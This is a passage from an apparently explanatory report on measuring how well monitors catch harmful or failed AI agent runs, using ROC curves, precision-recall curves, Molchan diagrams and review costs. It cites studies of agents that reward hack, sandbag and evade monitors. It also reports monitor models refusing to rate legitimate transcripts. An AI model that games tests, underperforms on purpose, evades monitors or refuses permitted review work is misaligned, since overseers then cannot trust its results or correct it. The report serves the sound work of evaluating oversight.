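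Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, show how much more this figure can change than the area does. They collected 331 command-line tasks with automatic checks that an agent could cheat, and told three leading models to look for ways to do so, which produced 3,632 hacks. They had GPT-5.4 give each hack a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and compared these scores with those of 2,352 honest runs. They repeated the test after rewriting the agent's reasoning to remove open mentions of hacking, and again after deleting everything the agent wrote except its commands.

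| What the judge could read | AUROC | Recall at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning and actions | 0.97 | 82% |
| Rewritten reasoning and actions | 0.95 | 62% |
| Actions only | 0.92 | 44% |

The area under the curve fell by about 0.05, while the miss rate tripled from 18% to 56%. In the invented deployment, catches would fall from about 16 a day to 9, with about 500 false alarms either way.

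The first row probably overstates what reading an agent's reasoning can achieve because, as Belenky and colleagues point out, the instruction to cheat was still visible in those transcripts. A classifier that only counted words in the first two actions could reach an area of about 0.97. The drop from 62% to 44% is a fairer estimate of what reasoning contributes, since neither version contains the instruction. The rewritten runs still contain some giveaways. Belenky and colleagues checked them with another model, which flagged 34% for mentions of having been assigned to cheat.

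The evaluation organisation METR built a different test set, MALT, from 10,919 transcripts of agents working on 403 software and research tasks, using 21 models. In 103 transcripts, agents cheated without being told to. Another 1,505 contain behaviour that METR mostly obtained by instructing Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag (underperform on purpose or sabotage the task). METR tested its monitors only on transcripts that people had reviewed, including 1,014 benign ones, because the unreviewed ones contain some label errors. The best monitors had AUROCs of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. METR estimated that its staff could handle a false-alarm rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

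In METR's test, hiding the agent's reasoning made little difference to detecting reward hacking but made sandbagging harder to detect. METR suggests that cheating usually leaves traces in the code, whereas an agent that underperforms on purpose may leave none outside its reasoning. The reward-hacking result seems to conflict with *Terminal Wrench*, but it is weak evidence because METR had few reward-hacking runs with visible reasoning.

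Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated METR's test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest caught nearly all the reward hacking, up from 87% in METR's test, and around 80% of the sandbagging, which was hardly changed. They also found that catching the remaining cases means accepting more false alarms. They consider such monitors very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not yet good enough where an overseer must catch nearly every instance.

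Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate also has drawbacks. It uses only one point on the curve, and the highest-scoring benign episodes determine where that point lies. In a test with 1,014 benign transcripts, about 51 score above the 5% threshold, but only about 10 score above a 1% threshold. Relabelling a handful of them could change the threshold and the recall. Having few harmful episodes also makes the recall estimate less precise. If METR's test included all 103 reward-hacking runs, sampling error alone would leave the true recall anywhere from about 80% to 92%.

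Coarse scores also produce a curve with few real points and long straight stretches between them. METR, for example, asked monitors for ratings from 0 to 10, and they rarely used the numbers in between. If 5% falls on a straight stretch, no threshold produces it, and an overseer could reach the stated recall only by flagging some of the tied episodes at random.

Overall recall at a single false-alarm rate can also hide a type of misbehavior that the monitor often misses. *hacktrace* (2026) detects shortcuts that models take while writing code. With one threshold set for 1% false positives, its MultiMax detector caught 92% of shortcuts across all test runs but only 71% in runs where the agent could edit the tests. Kezendirane tested Gemini on scripted agents that inflated their score by adding easy, irrelevant orders to the list, a trick that no prompt described. Gemini flagged none of the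 first 5 such episodes and none of 25 new ones, although it usually described the action correctly. Recall figures and ROC curves cover only the kinds of harm in the test set.

### Partial area

An evaluator who is unsure whether the overseer can handle a false-alarm rate of 1% or 5% may want to average recall over a range of rates rather than rely on one point on the ROC curve. This average is the partial area, meaning the area under the curve up to a chosen false-alarm rate, divided by that rate. Up to 5%, the first invented monitor has an average recall of 72% and the second 43%, although their full AUROCs are equal.

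Somebody still has to choose the upper limit, and the average includes thresholds that the overseer will never use. Two monitors can also tie on partial area and differ at 1%, for the same reason that they can tie on the whole area. Reports also need to name the version they use, because the same part of the same curve can give three different numbers. For the first monitor, the raw partial area is 0.036 and the average recall is 0.72. Some software rescales partial area so that random flagging scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, which gives 0.86.

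### Precision–recall curves

None of the measures so far depends on how rare harm is, which makes it easy to forget. On a ROC plot, setting C looks excellent, close to the top-left corner, yet 97% of its alarms are false. A precision–recall curve replaces the false-alarm rate with precision, so this problem becomes visible. The earlier odds formula, rearranged, gives precision from the ROC curve at any prevalence:

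precision = *p* × recall / [*p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × *f*]

| Setting | Recall | Precision when 0.2% of episodes are harmful | Precision when 50% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 44% | 99.8% |
| B | 70% | 12% | 98.6% |
| C | 85% | 3.3% | 94.4% |
| D | 96% | 0.5% | 70.8% |

The last column shows what the evaluator would see on a balanced test set, which would badly mislead the company about its workload. Average precision, a common summary of the curve, is about 0.93 on the balanced set and 0.22 in the deployment. Random flagging has a precision equal to the prevalence, so its average precision is 0.5 on the balanced set and 0.002 in the deployment. Average precisions from two test sets are therefore comparable only if the prevalence is the same. The evaluator can instead measure recall and false-alarm rate on a test set with plenty of harmful episodes, then use the formula to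 calculate precision at the prevalence expected in deployment. The result is only as accurate as the estimate of prevalence, which for harmful episodes is often a guess.

Joining points on a precision–recall plot with straight lines overstates the monitor's precision, although straight lines are fine on a ROC plot. Halfway between settings A and B, recall is 55% and the false-alarm rate is 0.55%, so the company gets 11 catches and 55 false alarms, a precision of 17%. A straight line between the precisions at A and B would give 28%.

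Neither axis shows the number of alarms. A reader can calculate it by dividing the number of catches by the precision. For setting B, this gives 14 / 0.123, or about 114 alarms a day. Plotting the share of episodes flagged on one axis avoids this step.

### Scores that drift as episodes grow

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding two points to every score leaves it unchanged. But a deployed monitor has a fixed threshold, so the same shift could make it flag almost everything.

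Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Paranoid Monitors* that AUROC is inadequate for long transcripts. They took runs in which an agent pays a user's debts by bank transfer and lengthened them with irrelevant email and file searches. Each harmful run had a benign counterpart that differed only in the violation, such as a payment to a misspelled address. Monitors built on seven Claude models rated the runs from 1 to 5 for suspicion. The paper scores these monitors by their "suspicion gap", the mean rating of harmful runs minus the mean rating of benign ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the monitor, the gap shrank to almost zero once transcripts exceeded 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read). The gap stayed above 1.5 for most kinds of violation when one model first extracted the relevant facts and a second judged only those.

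The experiment gives good reason to test monitors on long episodes, although the inserted searches are artificial. Its case against AUROC is less convincing. If a monitor can no longer distinguish harmful runs from their benign twins, AUROC at that length will normally fall towards 0.5 too. Neither AUROC nor the suspicion gap changes when all ratings rise by the same amount. If benign runs went from 1 to 3 and harmful ones from 3 to 5, the gap would stay at 2 and AUROC at each length would stay at 1. But a monitor that raises an alarm at 3 or above would flag every long benign run. Reporting the false-alarm rate at the actual threshold separately for short and long episodes would reveal the change.

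Some episodes may get no score because the monitor refuses to rate them. When agents split a forbidden payment into smaller ones, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to rate any of the transcripts under 40,000 tokens, apparently because it mistook the question for a request to help with money laundering. Hall and Thompson had to leave out Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 because both refused to review METR's transcripts. A ROC curve can't include episodes without scores. If the evaluator drops them, and refusals are most common on harmful episodes, the curve will make the monitor look better than it is. A harmful episode that the monitor refuses to rate is a miss unless the refusal itself raises an alarm.

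### Spotting hard tasks instead of bad runs

A monitor can also achieve a high AUROC using only information about the task, not the agent's behaviour. The clearest evidence for this concerns failed episodes rather than harmful ones.

In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) give an example with two programming tasks, each attempted ten times by the same agent. The agent solves one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses no information from the runs gives every attempt at the first task a failure score of 0.1 and every attempt at the second a score of 0.9. The ten failures and ten successes make 100 pairs. In 81 pairs, a failure on the hard task correctly scores higher than a success on the easy one. In 18 pairs, both runs come from the same task and tie, and the predictor ranks the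 remaining pair wrongly. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100, or 0.90, even though it cannot distinguish failures from successes within either task.

In general,

pooled AUROC = *w* × (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − *w*) × (AUROC across tasks)

where *w* is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same task and the same model. In the example *w* is 18%, but it shrinks as the number of tasks grows. In the largest collection that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, about one pair in 4,000 was of this kind. A monitor's ability to recognise a run that is going wrong then has almost no effect on the pooled figure.

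Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, examined 3,492 attempts by seven recent models at 500 software problems. They too found that nearly all the pairs (99.66%) were of attempts at different problems. Each model tried each problem only once, so their within-task figures compare different models on the same problem, whereas those of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compare attempts by the same model on the same problem.

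| Study and runs | What the predictor uses | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, 80,036 runs by Llama 3 agents | Failure rate of the task and model | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| | First 2 turns of the run | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| | First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| | First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, 67,074 runs by a Qwen agent | Failure rate of the task | 0.97 | 0.50 |
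| | First 2 to 20 turns | 0.66–0.67 | 0.49–0.50 |
| Shi and Assunção, 2,840 runs still going at step 20 | Other models' failure rate on the problem | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| | Which model is running | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| | Which model, and length of the run so far | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| | Text of the run so far | 0.63 | 0.61 |

The failure rates reach a pooled AUROC above 0.9 without reading the run, but they can't be used as monitors because they require knowing how other attempts turned out. The predictors that read the run had pooled scores well above chance, but early on they could barely separate a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. With the Qwen agent, they could not separate them at all, even after 20 turns. The Llama figures improve later, but fewer than half of the runs lasted 20 turns, and the 20-turn row covers only those.

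Comparing runs of the same task is not enough if the runs come from different models. Shi and Assunção's text predictor scored 0.61 when comparing runs of the same problem, but only 0.42, worse than chance, on pairs where the generally stronger model failed and the weaker one succeeded. It had apparently learned to recognise the weaker models. Once Shi and Assunção accounted for problem difficulty and model identity, the text of the run added no measurable predictive value.

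A monitor can also get a high AUROC just because harmful episodes are longer. Suppose a monitor gives every action a random number and scores each episode by its highest one. If harmful episodes have 200 actions and benign ones have 50, the highest of all 250 numbers falls in the harmful episode 80% of the time. The monitor therefore has an AUROC of 0.80, even though its scores ignore what the agent did. Length can affect results more subtly when an evaluator tests a monitor "halfway through" each run. Finding the halfway point requires the final length, which nobody knows while the agent is still working, so Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues counted turns from the start instead.

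Pooling several collections of episodes has a similar effect. Quan and colleagues warn that a detector can get a high pooled score by separating easy hacks in one source from easy benign responses in another. Their best detector, Qwen 3.5 Flash, had an AUROC of 0.962 over all sources pooled and 0.943 when they averaged the AUROCs of the individual sources. For GPT-5 Nano the average was higher, 0.857 against 0.817 pooled, so pooling doesn't always inflate the score. The average also hides large differences between sources. The four strongest detectors tested on every source did worse on MALT and TRACE, the two sources in which agents use tools over many turns, than on the rest. Their accuracy was 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points lower, their AUROC 7.7 to 12.2 points lower, and their recall at the common threshold 24.7 to 28.4 points lower. These two sources most resemble a real agent deployment,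 but they differ from the others in several ways, so tool use may not be the cause of the drop.

It is less clear how much these shortcuts inflate AUROC for harmful conduct. Belenky and colleagues trained one version of their reward-hacking detector on actions alone and compared hacked and clean runs of the same task. The AUROC was 0.72, the same as across all tasks, so that detector was not relying on the task description. An evaluator can make the same check whenever a test set contains harmful and benign runs of the same task. If the test set has no such runs, the monitor should at least beat a baseline that uses only the task, the model and the length of the episode. A monitor that only recognises risky tasks may still help an overseer decide where to look, but it cannot pick out the one harmful run among many attempts at the same task.

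## Drawing the Molchan diagram: activity flagged against episodes missed

A Molchan diagram plots the miss rate *n* against the alarm fraction τ, with one point for each threshold. When the unit is a whole episode, τ is the share of all episodes that raise an alarm, whether the alarm is true or false. An overseer who knows how many episodes reviewers can open each day can find that limit on the horizontal axis and read off the share of harmful episodes the monitor would miss. The diagram is named after G. M. Molchan, a mathematician who worked on earthquake prediction.

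### Paying for time under alarm

Molchan (1990), in *Strategies in the Prediction of Strong Earthquakes*, treated prediction as a problem of keeping losses low, where the losses depend on the fraction of earthquakes missed and the fraction of time spent under alarm. An earthquake alarm can last for months, and the protective measures cost money for as long as it lasts. Molchan (1997), in *Earthquake Prediction as a Decision-making Problem*, therefore gives an alarm a cost per unit of time. Counting false alarms would work less well, because a forecaster who declared a permanent alarm for Japan would predict every Japanese earthquake without a false alarm.

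Agent monitors rarely leave an alarm on for months, but each flagged episode takes reviewer time, so the share of episodes flagged can replace the share of time under alarm. Both axes must count the same unit, or the chance line changes.

### Corners, diagonal and curve

A monitor that never raises an alarm is in the top-left corner, where τ is 0 and *n* is 1. Molchan calls this the optimist's strategy. Under the pessimist's strategy, the monitor flags everything and is in the bottom-right corner, with no misses and an alarm fraction of 1. A monitor that flags a fraction τ of episodes at random misses a fraction 1 − τ of the harmful ones, so its points lie on the diagonal between those corners, *n* = 1 − τ.

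A useful monitor lies below the diagonal, and the closer it is to the bottom-left corner, the better. A monitor above the diagonal is worse than chance, and reversing all its verdicts would move it the same distance below the diagonal.

The best achievable curve never bulges upward, because an overseer can always mix two settings. If a coin toss decides whether each episode goes to setting A or setting B of the invented monitor, the result lies halfway between their two points, with about 0.66% of episodes flagged and 45% of harmful ones missed. If a measured curve does bulge upward, the overseer can replace the bulge with a straight line by mixing the settings on either side.

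Mixing also works with two different monitors. The two invented monitors with equal areas under their ROC curves had opposite strengths. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the first raises 516 alarms a day and catches 17 harmful episodes. At 20%, the second raises about 2,016 and catches 19.6. Sending a random half of the episodes to each monitor at these settings raises about 1,266 alarms a day and catches about 18.3 harmful episodes. With the same number of alarms, the first monitor alone would catch about 17.5 and the second about 16.8.

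Moving right along the finished curve always means more alarms and fewer misses. Molchan points out that we can't rank points on the curve without knowing how serious each of the two errors is.

### From false-alarm rate to alarm fraction

Harmful episodes make up a share *p* of the total, and the monitor flags 1 − *n* of them. Benign episodes make up the other 1 − *p*, and it flags *f* of those. Adding the two gives the alarm fraction:

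τ = *p*(1 − *n*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

For setting B this is 0.002 × 0.70 + 0.998 × 0.01, or 1.14%, which is 114 of the day's 10,000 episodes.

| Setting | Episodes flagged per day | Alarm fraction τ (episodes) | Miss rate *n* | Miss rate if the same number were flagged at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 0.18% | 60% | 99.8% |
| B | 114 | 1.14% | 30% | 98.9% |
| C | 516 | 5.2% | 15% | 94.8% |
| D | 3,961 | 39.6% | 4% | 60.4% |

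Turning a ROC curve upside down gives a plot of miss rate against false-alarm rate, which looks almost the same as this one. Rearranging the formula shows how far apart the two plots are:

τ − *f* = *p*(1 − *n* − *f*)

Each point on the Molchan diagram lies to the right of its ROC counterpart by that amount, which can't exceed *p*. In the invented deployment the shift is at most 0.2 percentage points, too small to see.

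The plots differ when harm is common. In the *Terminal Wrench* test set, 61% of the runs were hacks, so a perfect monitor would have flagged 61% of all runs. The judge that read everything flagged about 52% at a 5% false-alarm rate. In general, a perfect monitor sits at τ = *p*, not in the bottom-left corner, and no monitor can get below the straight line from the top-left corner to that point.

The difference can also matter when harm is rare, if the threshold is strict. Setting A has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so a company that planned from the ROC curve would expect 10 needless reviews a day. Its reviewers would open 18 episodes a day, because they must also read the 8 true alarms.

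Unlike a ROC curve, a Molchan diagram is valid for only one prevalence. As with precision, the evaluator can use the formula to convert test results to the prevalence expected in deployment.

### Where a loss line touches the curve

Molchan's main result tells a forecaster when to raise an alarm. Suppose earthquakes strike at an average rate of λ a year. Let *a* be the loss that a successful prediction prevents and *b* the cost of keeping an alarm on for a year. The average yearly loss, leaving aside damage that no warning could prevent, is

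loss = *a*λ*n* + *b*τ

In any short stretch of time, the earthquake rate *r*, given everything the forecaster knows, may be far above or below the average. Keeping the alarm on adds *b* per unit of time to the total loss. Leaving it off adds *ar* on average, where *a* is the loss per earthquake that a warning would have prevented. The alarm is therefore worthwhile when *r* is at least *b*/*a*. The total loss is the sum over all such stretches, so following this rule in each one minimizes the total.

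The same answer can be read from the diagram. All points with the same loss lie on a straight line that slopes down to the right with a steepness of *b*/(*a*λ), and lines closer to the bottom-left corner mean smaller losses. Sliding the line towards that corner until it just touches the curve gives the best operating point. The curve is as steep as the line there, so a slightly larger alarm fraction would reduce the loss from misses by as much as it increased the loss from alarms.

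For agents, one episode replaces one unit of time, and the prevalence *p* replaces λ. The rate *r* becomes the probability that this particular episode is harmful, given what the monitor has read. An overseer should flag the episode when that probability is at least *b*/*a*, where *b* is now the cost of dealing with one alarm and *a* the loss avoided by catching one harmful episode. (Putting money values on *a* and *b* is a separate problem.)

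If catching a harmful episode is worth 100 reviews, the overseer should flag any episode with at least a 1% chance of being harmful. The daily loss, counted in reviews, is then 1,218 at setting A, 714 at B, 816 at C and 4,041 at D, compared with 2,000 for a monitor that never flags anything. The loss is lowest at B, where the loss line touches the curve.

A small change in how misses are weighed against alarms does not always move the touching point. Going from A to B adds 96 alarms and 6 catches, or 16 alarms per extra catch. Going from B to C adds 402 alarms and 3 catches, or 134 alarms per extra catch. Setting B is therefore the best of the four whenever a catch is worth between 16 and 134 reviews. Precision is a poor guide here because it averages over all alarms. At setting C, 3.3% of alarms are true, but only about 0.75% of the alarms that C adds to B's are true.

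An overseer can use the diagram even though few monitors produce real probabilities and a suspicion score of 0.8 seldom means an 80% chance of harm. If the score ranks episodes in order of their true probability of harm, its curve is the best one available from that evidence, and the overseer can still use the loss line to find the right point. If the ranking is poor, the loss line gives only the best point on a worse curve.

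The result also covers nonlinear losses. Molchan requires only that the loss rise with both errors and that the region of acceptable points be convex for any level of loss. The loss of an overseer with a fixed alarm budget meets both conditions. The acceptable region ends at a vertical line marking the budget, and the best point is where the curve crosses that line.

Molchan describes a cautious rule for a forecaster who has no idea of the ratio between *a* and *b*, which is to keep the larger of *n* and τ as small as possible. This normally makes them equal. Two well-known earthquake prediction algorithms of the time, CN and M8, ended up near that point, though not by design. Both errors were about 25–30% for CN and about 33% for M8. Under this rule, the invented monitor would miss 12.6% of harmful episodes and flag 12.6% of all episodes, or about 1,260 a day. If a catch is worth 100 reviews,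 the total loss is roughly twice that of setting B. An overseer with even a rough idea of the ratio should probably ignore the cautious rule.

Molchan also extends the theory to several levels of alarm, which suits agents because an overseer can log an episode, read it or pause it. Each response adds some loss of its own and prevents some loss when the threat is real. The best response is the one with the lowest expected net loss. Suppose a quick look adds 1 unit of loss and prevents 30 when the episode is harmful, while pausing the agent adds 10 and prevents 100. The overseer should do nothing below a 3.3% chance of harm, take a quick look from there to about 13%, and pause the agent above that. A third response that added 6 and prevented 40 would not be the best choice at any probability.

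### Reducing the diagram to one number

Probability gain is recall divided by alarm fraction, (1 − *n*)/τ. It is the ratio of harmful episodes the monitor catches to those random flagging would catch with the same number of alarms. Since precision equals *p*(1 − *n*)/τ, the gain is also precision divided by prevalence. The gain is 222 at setting A, 62 at B, 16 at C and 2.4 at D.

Those figures fall steadily as the monitor catches more, which is why Molchan rejects probability gain as the sole measure of a predictor. Like precision, probability gain can be highest for a monitor that raises almost no alarms. If those few alarms are all correct, the gain in the invented deployment is 500, the highest possible at a prevalence of 0.2%.

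The gain also depends on how many safe episodes are in the log. If the company added 10,000 trivially safe episodes a day and the monitor flagged none of them, setting B's alarm fraction would halve and its gain would double to 123, with the same alarms and catches. Kagan (2018), in *Testing long-term earthquake forecasts*, describes the same effect when a forecast region is enlarged. Long-term forecasts for two regions of the western Pacific had gains of about 5 to 10 over random guessing, but both regions were already drawn tightly around the active zones. Extending either region into quiet areas would raise its score considerably.

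Another summary is the curve's greatest vertical distance from the diagonal, which is the largest value of 1 − *n* − τ. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *A paradigm for developing earthquake probability forecasts based on geoelectric data*, used this distance to choose among hundreds of thousands of alarm rules for electrical signals in the ground in Taiwan. The distance avoids the main fault of probability gain, because a monitor that never raises an alarm scores 0. The four settings score 0.40, 0.69, 0.80 and 0.56, so setting C is best by this measure.

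Choosing the point furthest from the diagonal, however, amounts to using a loss line parallel to it, which sets *ap* equal to *b*. At a prevalence of 0.2%, the overseer would be treating one catch as worth exactly 500 reviews, even if nobody had chosen that ratio. The distance also equals Youden's J multiplied by 1 − *p*, and J likewise preferred C to B. Kagan adds that two very different predictors can have the same sum of errors. A monitor that flags 1% of episodes and misses 40% scores 0.59, and so does one that flags 40% and misses 1%, but hardly any overseer would consider them equally good.

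The area skill score uses the whole curve. Zechar and Jordan (2008), in *Testing Alarm-Based Earthquake Predictions*, define it from the area above the curve, so that 1 means perfect skill and random alarms score 0.5 on average. For episodes it is closely tied to the area under the ROC curve:

area skill score = *p*/2 + (1 − *p*) × AUROC

In the invented deployment, the area skill score and AUROC are both 0.94, and they share the weakness of depending mostly on thresholds that would exceed the company's alarm budget. On a test set in which half the episodes are harmful, the same monitor's area skill score is 0.72, and even a perfect monitor's is only 0.75. Seismologists don't encounter this lower maximum in time-based diagrams because an earthquake takes up practically none of the time axis.

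The area also adds limited information once the greatest distance, *H*, is known. In *Space-Time Earthquake Prediction*, Molchan (2008) rescales the area so that random flagging scores 0 and proves that *H* determines the rescaled area to within about an eighth. The estimate is *H*(3 − *H*)/2. For the invented monitor, the estimate and the true value are both 0.88.

When harmful episodes are few, luck strongly affects both scores. Biondini and Gasperini (2023), in *Comparison between alarm-based and probability-based earthquake forecasting methods*, give the variance of the area skill score as 1/(12*N*) for *N* earthquakes. With 10 harmful episodes the standard deviation is 0.09, so a monitor that scores episodes at random would usually get an area skill score between about 0.32 and 0.68. Luck can only raise the greatest distance, because that score is the best result over all thresholds.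 With 10 harmful episodes, random scores produce a greatest distance of 0.18 on average, and one random monitor in twenty exceeds 0.37. With 100 harmful episodes, the average falls to about 0.06.

### Could the catches be luck?

Zechar and Jordan test a single operating point with the same binomial calculation that seizure researchers use. When both axes count episodes, random flagging catches each harmful episode with probability τ, whatever its length.

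Suppose a test contains 10 harmful episodes and the monitor flags 10% of all episodes. Random flagging would catch one harmful episode on average. It would catch at least two in 26% of tests, at least three in 7.0% and at least four in 1.3%. The monitor must therefore catch at least four to beat chance by the usual 5% standard.

With so few episodes, the test often fails to detect real skill. A monitor with a true recall of 40%, four times the chance rate, would catch three or fewer of the 10 in about 38% of tests. Passing also shows little, because the test only checks whether the monitor is better than flagging at random. At an alarm fraction of 1%, a monitor could pass by catching two of the 10 harmful episodes and missing the other eight.

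The test is valid only if the evaluator fixed the threshold before looking at the results. Catching four episodes with 10% of activity flagged put the monitor 0.30 below the diagonal. If the evaluator had tried every threshold and reported the best one, random scores would fall at least that far below the diagonal somewhere on the curve in about 14% of tests, so the result would no longer pass the test. *ANADEF* (Mohammadigheymasi, Mousavi and Pombo, 2026) handles this problem in a study of earthquakes in Iran by shuffling the data many times and choosing the best thresholds again for each shuffle, so that the random alarms get the same advantage as the real ones.

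The binomial test also assumes that harmful episodes occur independently, though one stolen account or one hostile web page may cause a dozen in an afternoon. Luen and Stark (2008), in *Testing earthquake predictions*, explain that chance success is hard to define. Some tests hold the predictions fixed and calculate how many would succeed if earthquakes struck at random. Real earthquakes come in clusters, so if the random ones don't, a rule that only predicts more earthquakes after each one can seem skilful. For agents, a rule that flagged everything from an account for an hour after a confirmed theft could pass the binomial test without using any information from the later episodes. Counting a whole cluster as one event would make the test more valid but leave even fewer events to test with.

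### When some traffic is riskier than the rest

A monitor can also beat the diagonal just by flagging the kinds of episodes where harm is common. Suppose 10% of a company's episodes involve production servers, and those episodes contain 80% of the harm. A rule that flags all of them, without examining the agent's behaviour, has an alarm fraction of 10%, a miss rate of 20% and a probability gain of 8. If the test contained 10 harmful episodes and the rule caught eight, the binomial probability of catching at least that many by chance would be about one in 2.7 million.

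Seismologists have the same difficulty, since anyone can predict that the next large earthquake will strike a region that already has many. Their remedy is to charge more for alarms in active regions. The weighted alarm fraction is

τ_w = *w*₁τ₁ + *w*₂τ₂ + …

where τ₁ is the share of the first class flagged, *w*₁ is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. With ordinary counting, each class's weight is its share of the traffic. Molchan proves that strategies that use no information beyond the class all fall on the diagonal only if each class's weight is its share of the events. The server class then has a weight of 0.8, so flagging all of it gives a weighted alarm fraction of 80%. With a miss rate of 20%, the rule lands exactly on the diagonal.

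A monitor that reads behaviour keeps some of its advantage when the alarm fraction is weighted. Suppose one flags 5% of server episodes, catching 70% of the harmful ones, and 0.5% of all other episodes, catching half of the harmful ones. It misses 34% of harmful episodes overall. Its plain alarm fraction is 0.95%, for a gain of 69, and its weighted alarm fraction is 4.1%, for a gain of 16. Reading behaviour therefore makes it about 16 times as good as chance, and knowing which class an episode belongs to accounts for the rest of the gain of 69.

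Biondini and Gasperini found that weighting can greatly change a real result. They tested three forecasting methods on the 27 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more that struck their Italian study area between 2012 and 2021. One method, EEPAS, forecasts large earthquakes from a rise in smaller ones. With alarms that stayed on for up to ten years, it caught 14 of the 27 with 21% of the area and time under alarm, a gain of 2.5. Weighting each place by its historical earthquake rate raised the alarm fraction to 48% and cut the gain to 1.1, hardly better than chance. Much of this poor result was due to leaving alarms on too long. Six-hour alarms caught the same 14 earthquakes with a weighted alarm fraction of 19%.

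A historical baseline can also be hard to improve on. Zechar and Jordan found that neither of two forecasts for California, one of them the official national hazard map, did significantly better than a simple model that only smoothed the locations of past earthquakes. Mohammadigheymasi and colleagues started from a map of past earthquake rates that caught 92.7% of large earthquakes with 38% of the area under alarm. Adding a measure linked to stress in the rock cut that area to 28%, but they had chosen the thresholds on the same earthquakes. The statistical significance of the improvement depended on how they shuffled the data, with p = 0.012 under one method and p = 0.057 under a stricter one.

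*Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 141 papers that used AI to forecast earthquakes and found that only 66.9% compared their model with any baseline. It also describes a neural network with 13,000 parameters for predicting where aftershocks would strike, which other researchers later matched with a two-parameter model.

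Weighting helps an evaluator judge how well a monitor reads behaviour, but an overseer should not use it to decide what to flag. Under Molchan's theory, the rule that does best on the weighted diagram flags an episode when its probability of harm is high relative to its class's normal rate. In the server example, 1.6% of server episodes and 0.04% of the others are harmful. An ordinary episode with a 2% chance of harm has 45 times the normal rate for its class, while a server episode with a 10% chance has only about six times. The weighted score would rank the ordinary episode higher, although a reviewer would be five times as likely to find harm in the server episode. An evaluator who weights τ also needs to report the plain alarm fraction, because that is the one that measures the reviewers' workload.

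The weights can be chosen to suit other purposes. For example, Molchan suggests weighting by population density to measure the social and economic burden of alarms. For agents, the closest equivalent may be the time needed to review each kind of episode.

### A monitor that flagged 94% of runs

Readers can calculate alarm fractions for studies that don't report them. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) turned records of agent runs into small maps of which kind of action tends to follow which. They built a monitor that replays each run on its map and raises an alarm when the agent seems to be looping. They wanted to predict whether the agent would fail its task, so the results below concern failed episodes, not harmful ones.

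On a set of programming runs called SWE-agent, the monitor had an F1 of 0.904, with a precision of 85.9% and a recall of 95.5%. Cho and colleagues also report a "lift" of 1.02 and a failure rate of 84.3%. Since 85.9 divided by 84.3 is 1.02, lift here is precision divided by prevalence, which is the probability gain. Dividing recall by lift gives the alarm fraction.

| Runs | Precision | Recall | Lift | Share of runs flagged | Failures missed | Failures missed by random flagging |
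|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (programming) | 85.9% | 95.5% | 1.02 | 94% | 4.5% | 6% |
| tau2-bench airline (customer service) | 76.0% | 79.2% | 1.27 | 62% | 21% | 38% |
| tau2-bench retail (customer service) | 31.0% | 60.0% | 0.95 | 63% | 40% | 37% |
| SWE-smith (programming) | 16.0% | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The SWE-agent figures correspond to 375 alarms on 400 test runs. The monitor caught 322 of 337 failures, and flagging the same number of runs at random would have caught about 316. It also flagged 53 of the 63 runs that succeeded. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the high failure rate dominates F1 on this set, and that flagging every run would have scored slightly higher, at 0.914.

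The monitor flagged every SWE-smith run and did slightly worse than chance on the retail runs. The airline result is better evidence of skill. It corresponds to 100 alarms on 160 runs, with 76 of 96 failures caught. Flagging 100 runs at random would catch 60 failures on average and reach 76 less than once in a thousand tries. An overseer would still have to deal with alarms on five out of eight runs.

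However, a lift of 1.02 makes the SWE-agent monitor look even weaker than it is. When 84% of runs fail, even a perfect monitor has a lift of only 1.19, because no more than 100% of its alarms can be correct. Cho and colleagues also tried stricter thresholds on the same runs, using only the measure of repetition. At the strictest threshold, every alarm was correct, so the lift reached 1.19. But the monitor flagged about 10% of runs and caught only 11.3% of failures, while flagging the same number of runs at random would have caught about 10%. The false-alarm rate was 84% at the headline setting and zero at the strictest, so when failures are this common, it separates the two settings more clearly than the Molchan diagram does.

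That false-alarm rate matters because Cho and colleagues propose using the alarms to stop failing runs early. They report that the headline setting raised its alarms 32% of the way through a run on average and would save 68% of the remaining computation. Stopping every flagged run would also have ended 53 of the 63 runs that were going to succeed.

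## Pricing human review of alarms

Suppose a reviewer at the invented company takes five minutes to read a flagged episode and decide what to do about it, at a cost of $10, and each missed harmful episode costs $500. The daily loss at each setting is then $10 times the number of alarms per day plus $500 times the number of misses per day. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with misses at $5,000.

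| Setting | Alarms per day | Hours of review | Cost of review | Harmful episodes missed | Total loss at $500 a miss | Total loss at $5,000 a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never alarms | 0 | 0 | $0 | 20 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| A | 18 | 1.5 | $180 | 12 | $6,180 | $60,180 |
| B | 114 | 9.5 | $1,140 | 6 | $4,140 | $31,140 |
| C | 516 | 43 | $5,160 | 3 | $6,660 | $20,160 |
| D | 3,961 | 330 | $39,610 | 0.8 | $40,010 | $43,610 |

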